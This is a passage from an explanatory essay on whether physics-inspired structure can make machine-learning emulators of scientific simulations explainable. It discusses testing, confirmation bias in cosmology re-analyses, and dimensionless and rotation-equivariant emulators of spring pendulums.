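# Can physics-inspired structure make machine-learning emulators explainable, and would that make scientific results more reliable?

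## Emulators in scientific analysis, and what it means to understand one

An emulator, called a surrogate in some fields, is a machine-learning model that stands in for a scientific simulation. A simulation is a program that computes predictions from the equations of a physical theory, and a single run often takes minutes or hours. Researchers therefore run the simulation a limited number of times, train the emulator on the inputs and outputs, and use the emulator for the rest of the analysis, which takes a small fraction of the computing time. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026), a review of the methods, describes the practice as standard across many sciences.

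A physicist who doubts a simulation can open the code and find the law of gravity or a table of nuclear reactions in it. An emulator often contains millions of fitted numbers, none of which has an obvious physical meaning. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, argued that emulators of this kind can push a field towards the results its researchers already expect. As a possible remedy, they noted that researchers are building emulators whose internal structure is more like that of physical models, so "maybe explainability will become possible". To judge whether this could work, we need to know what an emulator does in an analysis and what would count as explaining it.

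### From a simulation to a measurement

A small example is the simulation of nuclear reactions in the early universe. In the first minutes after the Big Bang, these reactions turned protons and neutrons into helium and a little deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The amounts depended on conditions at the time, so physicists can infer those conditions from the amounts astronomers measure. The simulation takes four parameters: the density of ordinary matter, the lifetime of a free neutron, the amount of any radiation beyond the known kinds, and the density of a "stiff" fluid that some theories place in the early universe. It follows 26 kinds of nuclei through 100 reactions and returns two numbers, the share of helium by mass and the ratio of deuterium to hydrogen. One run takes 20 to 30 seconds, according to *Accurate neural network emulator for primordial light element abundances* (Zhang,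 Diao and colleagues, 2025).

To learn about the parameters, a physicist picks values for them, runs the simulation and compares the prediction with the data. For helium the measured share is 0.245, with an uncertainty of 0.003. The likelihood turns the comparison into a score: it is the probability of obtaining the measured data if the chosen parameter values were the true ones. Zhang and colleagues use a common form, which up to a constant is

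$$\ln L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{[Y_{\rm obs}-Y_{\rm th}(\theta)]^2}{\sigma_{\rm obs}^2+\sigma_{\rm th}^2}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the four parameters, $Y_{\rm obs}$ for the measured amount, $Y_{\rm th}(\theta)$ for the predicted amount, and the two $\sigma$ terms for the measurement and theoretical uncertainties. If the theoretical uncertainty is negligible, a predicted helium share of 0.251 differs from the measured value by twice the measurement uncertainty, so its likelihood is about 14% of a perfect prediction's.

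The physicist then multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which describes what was known about the parameters before the data, and rescales the product so that it adds up to one. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over the parameters given the data. An estimate of the density of ordinary matter with its uncertainty, for example, summarizes a posterior.

Scientists usually estimate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible parameter values in small steps. At each step, the program computes the prior times the likelihood at a new point, and it is more likely to move there if the product is higher. The points along the path approximate the posterior. Roberts and colleagues say this usually requires between 100,000 and ten million evaluations, one after another. At 20 seconds each, they would take between 23 days and more than six years.

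An emulator replaces the simulation as the source of $Y_{\rm th}(\theta)$ and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Zhang and colleagues ran the simulation code 20,000 times, with parameter values spread over fixed ranges (neutron lifetimes from 875.5 to 884.5 seconds, for instance), and trained an emulator called BBNet on the results. A test chain of 1,000 steps took 16,860 seconds with the simulation and 2.3 seconds with BBNet. Researchers can also emulate the likelihood itself, usually its logarithm, which is a single number for each choice of parameters. However, such an emulator works for only one data set, and small errors in the logarithm become multiplicative errors in the posterior.

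### Inside a neural network

BBNet is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a separate number, called a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer gives the predictions. The intermediate results are latent variables, which the network computes to make its predictions but nobody observes in the world. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to shrink the difference between the predictions and the simulation's outputs. BBNet expands its four inputs into 4,096 intermediate numbers, and its roughly 200 million weights take up 768 mebibytes of memory.

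A physicist would learn very little from reading those numbers one by one, because very different weights can give the same predictions. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with zero, and sends the result on with a weight of 3. Weights of 4 and 1.5 would give the same output, since both pairs multiply a positive input by 6. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, also leaves the predictions unchanged, so a layer of ten units has more than three million equivalent orderings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such changes to the weights.

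Two networks can also learn different functions and still pass the same tests, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can produce many distinct models that look alike on data similar to the training data but behave differently in use. Which model a scientist gets depends on the inductive bias, a model's tendency, set by its design and training rather than by the data, to learn certain kinds of function. Neural networks, for example, tend towards smooth functions. Zhang and colleagues strengthened that tendency in BBNet by adding a penalty for predictions that changed sharply after a small change in the inputs. Smoothness suits helium production, where the amounts vary gently with the parameters, but it would suit a system with a sudden transition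 much less well.

### What a held-out test establishes

Researchers judge an emulator mainly by held-out testing, which compares it with simulation runs not used in its training. Zhang and colleagues used 80% of their runs to fit the weights, 10% to monitor the training, and 10% for the test. On the test runs, BBNet's typical error was 0.016% for helium and 0.05% for deuterium, while astronomers' measurement errors are a little over 1% for both. For parameter values drawn in the same way as the training runs, BBNet's error is therefore on average far too small to matter at the precision of current measurements.

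The posterior often occupies a small region whose position isn't known in advance, and Roberts and colleagues warn that an emulator that is accurate on average over the full range may still be poor there. An emulator can also be more accurate in that region. In *Neural network enhanced Bayesian global analysis of relativistic heavy ion collisions* (2026), the emulator did worst at the edges of the prior, where training runs were sparse, and its errors at 20 test points from the region of a first posterior were about 40% smaller than in the initial analysis. One remedy is to test the whole inference as well as the predictions. *A statistical framework for quantitative spectroscopy of luminous blue stars* (2026) does this by treating 400 new simulations as mock observations and checking whether the posterior recovers each one's input parameters. But Hogg and Villar point out that complete testing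 is often impossible. For example, cosmological simulations start from random initial conditions, and no finite set of tests can cover them all.

A harder problem comes from out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data a model was trained on. The code behind BBNet rejects a considerable part of the parameter ranges that Zhang and colleagues chose, whereas a neural network returns an answer for any four numbers. Sometimes that answer is visibly wrong. *Dark Quest II* (2026) describes an emulator of the matter power spectrum, which measures how strongly cosmic matter clumps at each scale. The emulator's predictions develop false oscillations at small scales when a user requests a resolution too far outside the training range. Other emulators remain accurate outside that range, but researchers have to check. In the cosmological analysis *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy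 (or both)?* (2026), between 4% and 11% of some posteriors lay beyond the nominal training range in one parameter, and it took direct comparisons with the original simulation to establish that the errors there were no worse than elsewhere.

Without such a comparison, the failure may go unnoticed. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (2026) reports on a network that works in the opposite direction from an emulator, estimating two cosmological parameters from the galaxies in a simulation. The network did well on held-out runs from the set of simulations used to train it. On a different set, it did no better than always guessing the average, and it gave narrow posteriors that excluded the true values, with no internal sign of a problem. For one parameter, the density of matter, most of the extra error came from runs with galaxy numbers beyond the training range, which a simple range check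 could have flagged. For the other, which measures how strongly matter clumps, the estimates were worse across the whole new set, so a range check would have missed much of the error.

Held-out tests also can't detect errors in the simulation itself, because an emulator that copies the simulation perfectly copies its mistakes too. Some nuclear reaction rates come from laboratory measurements, which have errors, and for deuterium these errors make the theoretical prediction more uncertain than the astronomical measurement. BBNet reproduces the predictions for one choice of rates, so its accuracy on test runs doesn't show whether those rates are right.

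### Interpretability and explainability

Understanding how an emulator works might reveal some of what testing misses, but "understanding" can mean two things, which Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. Interpretability is how far one can follow, at least roughly, the internal steps a model takes from its inputs to its output. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because interpretability concerns the form of the model. Explainability is how far one can match that understanding of the model to existing knowledge of the scientific subject, so it requires knowledge from outside the model.

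We can understand how a model's parameters affect its output without knowing why the model has the form it does. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and astronomers use a short formula with a few adjustable parameters to describe how a halo's density falls with distance from its centre. It is easy to see how each parameter changes the curve. But the formula is a fit to simulations, and Gambhir and colleagues note that physicists cannot explain why it has that shape or why so many halos follow the same pattern.

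They hold that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because one has to pick out some component or behaviour of the model before relating it to physics. A partial interpretation can be enough. For example, a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force may involve integrals that nobody could follow, but a physicist can still recognise how the answer scales with the strength of the force. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) had also put interpretation before explanation in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, arguing that a collection of interpretations becomes an explanation only when combined with knowledge from the field and a definite question to answer.

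Emulators can meet this standard fairly easily. Gambhir and colleagues think an emulator can remain largely a black box, because the simulation behind it already supplies most of the explanation, and researchers can add to that by testing the emulator in limiting cases until they know where it works and how it fails. Hogg and Villar want the methods to be explainable throughout the analysis. They disagree about whether the simulation's explanation can also count as the emulator's. It can only where the emulator and the simulation agree, and a sceptical reader of a surprising result would want to know whether they agree there.

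Either kind of understanding can be intrinsic or post-hoc. Intrinsic understanding is designed into a model, for example by building in a symmetry or by using only dimensionless inputs, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel. Post-hoc understanding comes from analysing a trained model, for example by ranking the inputs by their effect on the output. Symbolic regression searches for a formula, built from simple operations, that fits data or imitates a trained model. Scientists can use the formula itself as an intrinsically readable emulator, or fit it to a trained network as a post-hoc approximation.

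### From physical structure to reliable results

The hope that Hogg and Villar expressed depends on three claims, each of which can fail separately. The first is that physical structure makes parts of an emulator readable. The second is that the readable parts match known physics. The third is that this match helps scientists find errors or see where they can use the emulator.

Building physics-inspired structure into a network does not always make it interpretable. A network designed to respect a symmetry will respect it for every input, including inputs far from the training data, but the rest of its computation stays as opaque as before. Gambhir and colleagues say that such models may still need further tools before anyone can interpret them. The guarantee may well improve the predictions, but that improvement would come from the constraint and would not depend on anyone understanding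 the network.

When a readable part doesn't match known physics, it is unclear what to conclude. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist of Newton's time who applies symbolic regression to gravitational data and finds the expected $1/r$ energy plus a small, unexpected $1/r^3$ term. The physicist could blame the search method, lose trust in the model, or decide that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity does add a term of that form. An apparent match can also mislead. Particle physicists can often recover the mass of a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, from the latent variables of a network that classifies jets, but this does not prove that the network uses the mass to classify them.

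Finally, even a real match may not help in practice. Some do help. For example, users can see from the form of Newton's law that they should be wary of very small distances, where the predicted force grows without limit. But Gambhir and colleagues point out that if an analysis finds that a network depends on the inputs physicists expected, this shows only that the model is consistent with their expectations, not that it is correct. They advise scientists to decide, before looking inside a model, which findings would lead them to trust it, change it or discard it.

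## How an unexplained emulator can bias a field towards expected results

Hogg and Villar worry more about a faulty emulator's effect on a whole field than about the problem it causes for the team that uses it. Their argument depends only on scientists checking some results more carefully than others, so it applies even if emulators fail rarely and in no particular direction.

### Two experiments, one re-analysis

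Hogg and Villar imagine two cosmology experiments. Each has a large data set and needs so many predictions that it relies on a fast emulator, because the original simulations would take an enormous amount of computing. Experiment A finds values for the cosmological parameters close to what everyone expected. Experiment B finds something very surprising about the masses of neutrinos (light particles that barely interact with other matter) that conflicts with other measurements.

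B's result could be a discovery or the product of a small fault in the emulator, and the obvious way to find out is to repeat the analysis with the full simulation. A's result could come from a fault too, but few people would run a huge computation to confirm something nobody doubts. So researchers repeat B's analysis and, if the emulator was wrong, find the error. An equally large error behind A's result goes unnoticed, and the result stays in the literature as further support for the expected values.

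This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to scrutinize evidence less when it agrees with what one already believes. It can arise without anyone behaving badly, since a funder who can afford only one re-analysis has good reason to choose B. Hogg and Villar see no simple fix. A field could avoid the bias by planning to re-analyse every result with the full simulation, but then it would have little reason to build the emulator.

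### The argument in numbers

An invented example shows how the errors accumulate. Suppose researchers in a field run 200 analyses with emulators, and in 20 of them the emulator has a fault large enough to spoil the result. Ten of the faulty analyses give surprising results and the other ten give expected ones. Of the 180 sound analyses, nine also give surprising results. The researchers use the full simulation to re-run only the analyses with surprising results.

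The field therefore re-runs 19 analyses, finds ten faults and confirms nine surprises. The other 181 results stand without a re-run. Ten of them, or about 5.5%, are wrong, and all ten agree with expectation. The table shows the outcomes for the same 200 analyses if the field chose its re-runs differently.

| Results the field re-runs | Number of re-runs | Faults found | Wrong results left that look expected | Wrong results left that look surprising |
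|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All surprising ones | 19 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 19 chosen at random | 19 | about 2 | about 9 | about 9 |
| All | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The bias disappears when the choice of what to re-run doesn't depend on the result. With 19 random re-runs, the remaining errors are as likely to look surprising as to look expected, but there are about 18 of them instead of ten. Re-running the surprising results is a much better way to find faults, but every fault it misses supports what the field already believed.

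The harm depends on what the ten spoiled analyses would have found with a good emulator. If 5% of them would have been surprising, as among the sound analyses, the field has lost half a discovery on average. The rest would still have agreed with expectations, but with somewhat different numbers. The harm may be greater when researchers combine many results. If the true value of a parameter differs from the expected one, the surviving errors will tend to bias estimates towards the expected value, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

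The field would also get a misleading impression of its emulators. More than half of its re-runs exposed a fault, so people would learn to distrust surprising results, but nobody re-ran the expected ones. Also re-running 19 of the 181 expected results, chosen at random, could correct that impression, with about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one fault. This would double the number of re-runs and still miss most of the errors, but it's a compromise between re-running everything and trusting every expected result.

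### Why more testing may not help

A field would struggle to avoid the problem by testing each emulator thoroughly before anyone uses it. Hogg and Villar point out that no finite set of tests can cover all the random initial conditions, and that every test needs another computationally demanding simulation run.

The number of runs needed for a complete set of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Testing every combination of ten values for each of four inputs takes 10,000 runs, fewer than the 20,000 used to build BBNet, the emulator of nuclear reactions in the early universe. With eight inputs, it takes 100 million. If the input is a map with thousands of pixels, testing every combination is infeasible.

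Researchers don't always need to test every combination, though. If an emulator has only a few inputs and the simulation's output changes smoothly with each, a test at one point also gives some information about nearby points. Many cosmological emulators also predict only an average property, such as how strongly matter clumps at each scale, so they don't take the random initial conditions as input. The argument against finite testing is therefore strongest for emulators that take a whole map or field and predict another one.

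Networks with such large inputs can also react strongly to changes that look negligible. An adversarial attack is a change chosen to cause such a reaction. Horowitz and Melchior (2022), in *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, looked for such changes in maps of dark matter. They ran 10,000 coarse simulations, varying the density of matter and the strength of its clumping. They trained a network on 70% of the runs to estimate these two parameters from a flat map of the matter, and kept the rest for testing.

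Once the network did well on the test maps, they altered those maps in two ways. In the first, an adversarial attack, they calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel would make the network's answer worse, moved every pixel a small step in that direction, and repeated this ten times. The second, meant to be more realistic, changed each pixel by an amount that depended only on the density there, as a badly calibrated detector or some unforeseen effect of gas in galaxy clusters might.

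Either alteration changed the map's power spectrum, the standard measure of clumping, by less than 0.1%, but shifted the network's parameter estimates by about two standard deviations. A cosmologist who relied on the network might have reported new physics as a result.

Hogg and Villar cite this work as evidence that an emulator does not do precisely what the simulation does. The evidence is indirect, because the network estimated parameters from maps, the reverse of an emulator's task, and Horowitz and Melchior compared it with the power spectrum, not with a simulation. They tried only one network design, and they tuned the realistic alteration by hand until it had a large effect, so we can't tell how often a real instrument would produce one like it. An emulator that takes four numbers as input has no pixels that could carry such a pattern. But the experiment shows that a network can pass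 a held-out test and still go badly wrong on inputs that look almost the same as the test data.

### Whether simulations have the same fault

Hogg and Villar give two reasons why this bias is a particular concern with emulators, even though simulations also take a lot of computing. First, if a team does its original analysis with the simulation, repeating it takes about as much computing as doing it the first time. If the team uses an emulator, repeating the analysis with the simulation may take thousands of times more computing than the original did. In the test of BBNet, for example, the chain that used the simulation took more than 7,000 times as long as the one that used the emulator. Second, an emulator only approximates the simulation, so it introduces new errors, which makes checking more important.

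The reply about new errors seems stronger to me than the one about cost, because an emulator does not make the simulation more expensive to run. A funder who could afford a re-analysis before the emulator existed can still afford it.

Using an emulator in place of the simulation can add emulator error to an analysis. Emulators also let a field produce far more results than it could re-run with the simulation.

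The objection is still partly right, because a re-analysis with the full simulation finds only the emulator's faults. Mistakes in the simulation remain, and researchers are less likely to look for them when they get the answer they expected. Confirmation bias therefore exists without emulators, and Hogg and Villar claim that emulators amplify it.

### What happened to some real results

A few cases from recent cosmology can be compared with the two imaginary experiments, and one of them also concerns neutrino masses. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to at least 0.059 electronvolts, the unit physicists use for such small masses. Cosmologists can set an upper limit on the same sum, because heavier neutrinos would change how the universe expanded and how matter clumped. The latest upper limits are only slightly above the laboratory minimum.

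In *Neutrino decays as a natural explanation of the neutrino mass tension*, Franco Abellán (2026) examined whether neutrino decay would resolve the conflict. If neutrinos turned into unknown massless particles long ago, their mass would leave a weaker trace, and the cosmological limit would rise from 0.062 to 0.23 electronvolts. That result came from an emulator trained on 25,000 runs of CLASS, a program that computes how the contents of the universe evolve. Franco Abellán also did the analysis with CLASS itself, and the two posteriors agreed very well. The direct analysis took about 8,000 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). The emulator analysis took about 30, plus roughly 3,000 for the training runs.

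This is a documented check, made without the emulator, of a result that would remove a conflict between two kinds of measurement. But it does not quite match Hogg and Villar's experiment B, because earlier work had already found that such decays loosen the limit.

The same paper covers two scenarios in which neutrinos decay into lighter neutrinos, and the limit hardly changed in either. It went from 0.100 to 0.102 electronvolts in one and from 0.139 to 0.132 in the other. Neither result was checked directly, because a single CLASS prediction could take tens of core-hours, which made a full analysis impractical. Though the reason was computing time, this looks like the pattern that Hogg and Villar predicted, in which only the striking result is checked.

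The fall to 0.132 was also a surprise, since a simple estimate suggested that the limit should rise by up to 0.1. Franco Abellán explained the fall physically. The decays give the lighter neutrinos extra momentum, so they smooth out matter over a wider range of scales, which makes the cosmological data more sensitive to their mass. This explanation comes from the equations behind the simulation and doesn't depend on the emulator. It makes the direction of the change credible, although it can't confirm the exact figure.

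In another case, a surprising result disappeared when it was checked, but the check also relied on an emulator. Hydrogen gas absorbs some of the light from distant quasars, which are very bright galactic centres, and the pattern of absorption shows how strongly matter clumps on small scales. Earlier analyses of this pattern, called the Lyman-alpha forest, had disagreed with the Planck satellite's measurements of the early universe by 3.6 to 4.9 standard deviations. In *Emulating the Lyman-Alpha forest 1D power spectrum from cosmological simulations*, Walther, Schöneberg and colleagues (2024) ran 18 new simulations, trained a new emulator on them, and at first found a similar conflict of 3.8 standard deviations.

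They changed several assumptions in the analysis, and the conflict remained. Then they noticed that the best-fit value for the gas's average transparency was near the edge of the allowed range. Their earlier tests had shown that the emulator was less accurate near the edges of its training data. When they added an independent measurement of the transparency, which kept the best-fit value away from the edge, the conflict disappeared. The uncertainty on the strength of clumping also nearly doubled, which made agreement easier. We can't be sure that emulator error caused the original conflict, because the added measurement would have changed the fit even with a perfect emulator.

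Walther and colleagues had a strong reason to keep looking because their first answer disagreed with Planck. If it had agreed, they might well have stopped sooner, even if it was just as close to the edge. One protection against this is blinding, in which researchers hide the final answer from themselves until they have finished checking the method. In *Cosmological analysis of the DESI DR1 Lyman alpha 1D power spectrum*, Chaves-Montero, Font-Ribera and colleagues (2026) blinded their analysis of a newer and larger set of quasars. They also tried alternative emulators and included emulator error in their uncertainties. They note that some earlier analyses had left out emulator error, even though it can be the largest source of error.

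Blinding prevents a team from ending its checks as soon as it likes the answer, but it doesn't affect which published results other researchers choose to re-analyze.

Expected results do get some checks, especially when there is a published result to compare with. *Accelerated inference on accelerated cosmic expansion* (2024) describes emulators for a theory with extra dark energy in the early universe. Before applying them, the paper reproduces a published analysis using an emulator for the standard theory. Its value for the expansion rate differs from the published one by 0.24 standard deviations, and its limit on the neutrino masses by about 2%. Similarly, *Dark Scattering* (2024) first reproduces the official results of a galaxy survey for the standard theory, in minutes instead of the days the conventional code needs.

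These comparisons suggest that researchers do sometimes re-examine results like A's. But they mostly test emulators where the answer is already known. Researchers build many of these emulators to study new theories, which may have no earlier analysis to reproduce.

### What explainability would change

Hogg and Villar say that the bias "could be solved, or greatly alleviated" if scientists used fully explainable methods throughout an inference, but they added in 2024 that "right now there are no hopes for this". They were cautiously optimistic about emulators built more like physical models because of work by Villar and others, which includes networks that handle the units of their inputs consistently.

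They don't spell out how explainability would remove the bias. Presumably, physicists could examine the emulator directly instead of redoing the analysis, which would make it practical to check A as well as B. But the same bias would return if they examined the emulator only after a surprising result. Gambhir and colleagues recommend a safeguard that they compare to blinding, in which researchers write down beforehand when they would treat a result as a fault. This would help because it covers unsurprising results too.

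In their review, Gambhir and colleagues require less of emulators than Hogg and Villar do, because the simulation can supply most of the explanation and tests in limiting cases can supply the rest. One of their examples is a normalizing flow, a kind of network that represents probability distributions. Nobody can follow its internal steps, but researchers can vary the noise in its inputs and see how it behaves in different regimes. Gambhir and colleagues count it as explainable if its users know where it is valid and can understand its failures in terms of the physics it imitates. A similar test of BBNet would be to lengthen the neutron's lifetime, which should leave more neutrons and therefore produce more helium.

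Both sides want emulators to be explainable, and both accept that science can use things it doesn't fully understand. Hogg and Villar, for example, are content to use infrared detectors without knowing the solid-state physics in detail, as long as someone can test the detectors. The two sides disagree about how much a limited set of tests can establish. Gambhir and colleagues think well-chosen tests can show where an emulator is valid, and that the simulation's explanation applies to the emulator within that range. Hogg and Villar think the emulator could still fail somewhere between the tests.

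Which view is more convincing depends on the emulator. If it has a few inputs and smooth outputs, tests can cover the range well enough for the simulation's explanation to apply to the emulator too, but they can't if the input is a whole map. Tests in limiting cases also compare the emulator with behaviour that physicists already expect, so they are least informative about the unfamiliar conditions in which a real surprise might appear.

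Gambhir and colleagues concede some of this. They say that interpretability makes it easier to judge whether a model can withstand adversarial changes, and that nobody can tell whether a model will work on new data without knowing its inductive biases. Both points suggest that an emulator may need more interpretability than their general advice implies, at least when a result depends on inputs unlike any the emulator was tested on.

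Physical structure built into an emulator could help in a way that later inspection can't, because a symmetry guaranteed by the design holds in both experiment A and experiment B, whether or not anyone decides to check. Error bounds, or corrections that reweight the posterior using a limited number of simulation runs, could also treat both experiments equally if researchers applied them routinely. However, a symmetry rules out only the errors that violate it, so an emulator can respect every known symmetry and still predict the wrong number.

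## A springy double pendulum emulated from dimensionless inputs

Hogg and Villar based their hope for explainable emulators on two papers they had written with colleagues about building the rules of physics into machine learning. One such rule is that a law of nature can't depend on whether people measure length in metres or feet. In *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022), Villar, Yao and colleagues built that rule into an emulator of two weights hanging from springs. Physicists know the equations for this system exactly, which makes it easier to see what the rule contributes.

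### A time from a length, an acceleration and a mass

Suppose a physicist wants a formula for a time, such as the period of a pendulum, and only three quantities could matter: a length $L$ in metres, an acceleration $g$ in metres per second squared, and a mass $m$ in kilograms. The simplest guess is a product of powers, $L^a g^b m^c$, which has the units

$$\mathrm{m}^{a}\,(\mathrm{m\,s^{-2}})^{b}\,\mathrm{kg}^{c}=\mathrm{m}^{a+b}\,\mathrm{s}^{-2b}\,\mathrm{kg}^{c}$$

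To get seconds, the physicist needs $a+b=0$, $-2b=1$ and $c=0$. The only solution is $a=\tfrac12$, $b=-\tfrac12$, $c=0$, so

$$t=C\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $C$ is a number without units. The mass drops out because no other quantity contains kilograms that could cancel it. The formula also implies that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. Units alone can't supply $C$, which for small swings is $2\pi$. A pendulum one metre long therefore has a period of about two seconds on Earth.

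This kind of reasoning, called dimensional analysis, works because we can add or equate two quantities only if they have the same units. For the same reason, the input to a function such as the exponential must be dimensionless. Since $e^x = 1 + x + x^2/2 + \dots$, if $x$ were a length, the sum would combine a pure number, a length and an area.

An ordinary neural network breaks this rule in its first layer, where it adds up weighted inputs regardless of their units. It may still predict well if its inputs are in the same units as the training data, but its design doesn't ensure that its predictions change correctly when the units change.

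A model with this property is units equivariant. For example, Villar and colleagues consider a function that predicts a time and an energy from a length, a mass and an acceleration, the same kinds of input as in the pendulum example. Dividing the acceleration by 25, with the length and mass unchanged, must multiply the time by 5 and divide the energy by 25.

### The Buckingham Pi theorem

The general result behind this example is the Buckingham Pi theorem, named after Edgar Buckingham's paper of 1914, although Tarrus and Gisbert (2026), in *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions*, note that Vaschy had published an equivalent version in 1892. According to the theorem, any relationship that holds in every system of units can be written in the form

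$$y=P(x)\,\Phi(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_s)$$

Here $P(x)$ is a product of powers of the inputs with the same units as the output $y$, each $\pi$ is a dimensionless combination of the inputs, and $\Phi$ is some function of those combinations. The number of independent combinations is

$$s=\text{number of inputs}-\text{number of independent units}$$

A length, an acceleration and a mass involve three independent units, so $s=0$ and $\Phi$ can only be a constant. If the physicist adds the pendulum's starting angle, there are four inputs but still three units, so there is one dimensionless combination, the angle itself, and the period is $\sqrt{L/g}\,\Phi(\theta)$. Only independent units count. Three velocities involve both metres and seconds, but always as metres per second, so they have one independent unit and leave two dimensionless ratios.

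The theorem doesn't determine $\Phi$. Somebody has to derive it from the equations, measure it or train an emulator to approximate it.

### From units to equations in whole numbers

Villar and colleagues turned the theorem into a procedure a computer can carry out. The user writes the units of each input as a list of integer exponents, one for each base unit. With kilograms, metres and seconds as the base units, energy is written as $[1,2,-2]$, because a joule is one $\mathrm{kg\,m^2\,s^{-2}}$.

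Take a weight on a spring as an example. The inputs are the mass $m$, with units $[1,0,0]$; the stiffness of the spring $k$, which is the force needed per metre of stretch, $[1,0,-2]$; the spring's natural length $L$, $[0,1,0]$; and the acceleration due to gravity $g$, $[0,1,-2]$. A product of powers of these inputs is dimensionless if the powers satisfy one equation for each base unit:

$$\alpha_m+\alpha_k=0,\qquad \alpha_L+\alpha_g=0,\qquad -2\alpha_k-2\alpha_g=0$$

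Four inputs and three independent units leave one dimensionless combination, which appears in the equations as $mg/(kL)$. At rest, the weight stretches the spring by $mg/k$, so the combination is that stretch as a fraction of the spring's natural length. It would be 0.1 for a stiff spring that stretches by a tenth of its natural length and 10 for a very slack one.

Problems with more inputs lead to more equations, and a standard algorithm for solving linear equations in whole numbers finds a basic set of combinations from which one can build all the others. The network receives only dimensionless combinations and returns a dimensionless number. A final step multiplies that number by a product of inputs that has the right units, such as $kL^2$ for an energy. The emulator's predictions therefore scale correctly whatever weights the network has, even before training.

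The final factor isn't unique, since $mgL$ also has units of energy. Villar and colleagues suggest training models with several factors and combining them. Whole-number powers aren't always enough for this step. The pendulum's period, for instance, needs a square root, so an emulator limited to whole-number powers would have to predict the square of the period.

Users of the method must know the units of every input, and those units must be consistent with one another. A force in newtons and a speed in kilometres per hour aren't consistent, because newtons are defined using seconds, not hours. Users must also include every relevant constant of nature, because the method can't find a missing one, as Villar and colleagues show with the radiation from hot bodies.

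### Directions in space

Positions and momenta have directions, so the emulator should respect another symmetry, rotational symmetry. Rotating the whole apparatus, along with the direction of gravity, should rotate the predicted motion and change nothing else about it. In *Scalars are universal* (2021), Villar, Hogg and colleagues proposed a simple way to guarantee this using scalar products. The scalar product of two vectors is a single number, the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.

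They used a classical theorem that a function of vectors can be written in terms of their scalar products alone if no rotation or reflection changes its value. The scalar products are enough because they contain every length and angle, which fix the arrangement of the vectors except for its overall orientation. To predict a vector, a network can use the scalar products to compute one number for each input vector, multiply each vector by its number, and add the results.

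The total energy of a group of stars already has this form in Newton's theory, because it depends only on masses, speeds and distances. The force between moving electric charges can also be rewritten in this form with some algebra. But according to the 2021 paper, theories written this way are often longer and less clear than in their traditional form, so a structure that can express every law may still be hard to read. The paper also lists units among the symmetries its method didn't yet cover.

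*A simple equivariant machine learning method for dynamics based on scalars* (Yao, Storey-Fisher and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to the springy double pendulum. One weight hangs on a spring from a fixed pivot, and a second hangs on another spring from the first. Both can move in three dimensions, and their motion is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state grow quickly.

Their best emulator doesn't predict the motion directly. The network computes a single number, the total energy $H$, from the positions $q$ and momenta $p$. A standard equation solver then obtains the motion from the way this energy changes with each position and momentum:

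$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

After training on 500 starting states, this emulator had a typical relative error of 0.005, compared with 0.028 for a similar one without the rotation symmetry. However, every pendulum in the experiment had the same masses and springs, and Yao and colleagues left open whether the approach would work with different ones.

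### Recovering a formula for the energy

Villar and colleagues first tested dimensionless inputs on a single springy pendulum, using a basic form of symbolic regression. Its energy is

$$H=\frac{|p|^2}{2m}+\frac12 k\,(|q|-L)^2-m\,g\cdot q$$

where the terms are the energy of motion, the energy stored in the spring and the energy due to gravity. They gave the computer examples of the inputs with the corresponding energies and asked it to find this formula.

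The candidate terms were products of powers of nine numbers: the mass, the stiffness, the natural length, the magnitudes of the three vectors, and the scalar products between them. With powers no higher than two and a few further restrictions, there are 187,500 such terms, but only 286 of them are dimensionless. Dividing the energy by $kL^2$ makes it dimensionless too, and the correct answer becomes a sum of just five terms:

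$$\frac{H}{kL^2}=\frac12\frac{|p|^2}{mkL^2}+\frac12\frac{|q|^2}{L^2}-\frac{|q|}{L}+\frac12-\frac{m\,g\cdot q}{kL^2}$$

They fitted the coefficients to 8,192 examples by ordinary least squares, and to only 128 examples by the lasso, which favours formulas with few terms. Both fits recovered the correct formula, and their errors on new examples were as small as the computer's arithmetic allowed.

Fitting all 187,500 terms would have taken too much computing, so for comparison they added 500 randomly chosen terms with units to the 286 dimensionless ones. Both methods then failed to find the formula, and their mean squared errors were about ten times larger. The extra terms made selection much harder for the lasso, which had only 128 examples for 786 terms. The least-squares failure is more surprising, because 8,192 exact examples should be enough to determine 786 coefficients. Rounding errors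 may have caused it, since products of high and low powers can differ enormously in size.

The task was also easier because the list of candidates contained every term of the true formula. The experiment shows that using units can make the search for a formula far smaller, but it does not show that the search would succeed for a law with an unfamiliar form.

### Three tests of the double pendulum

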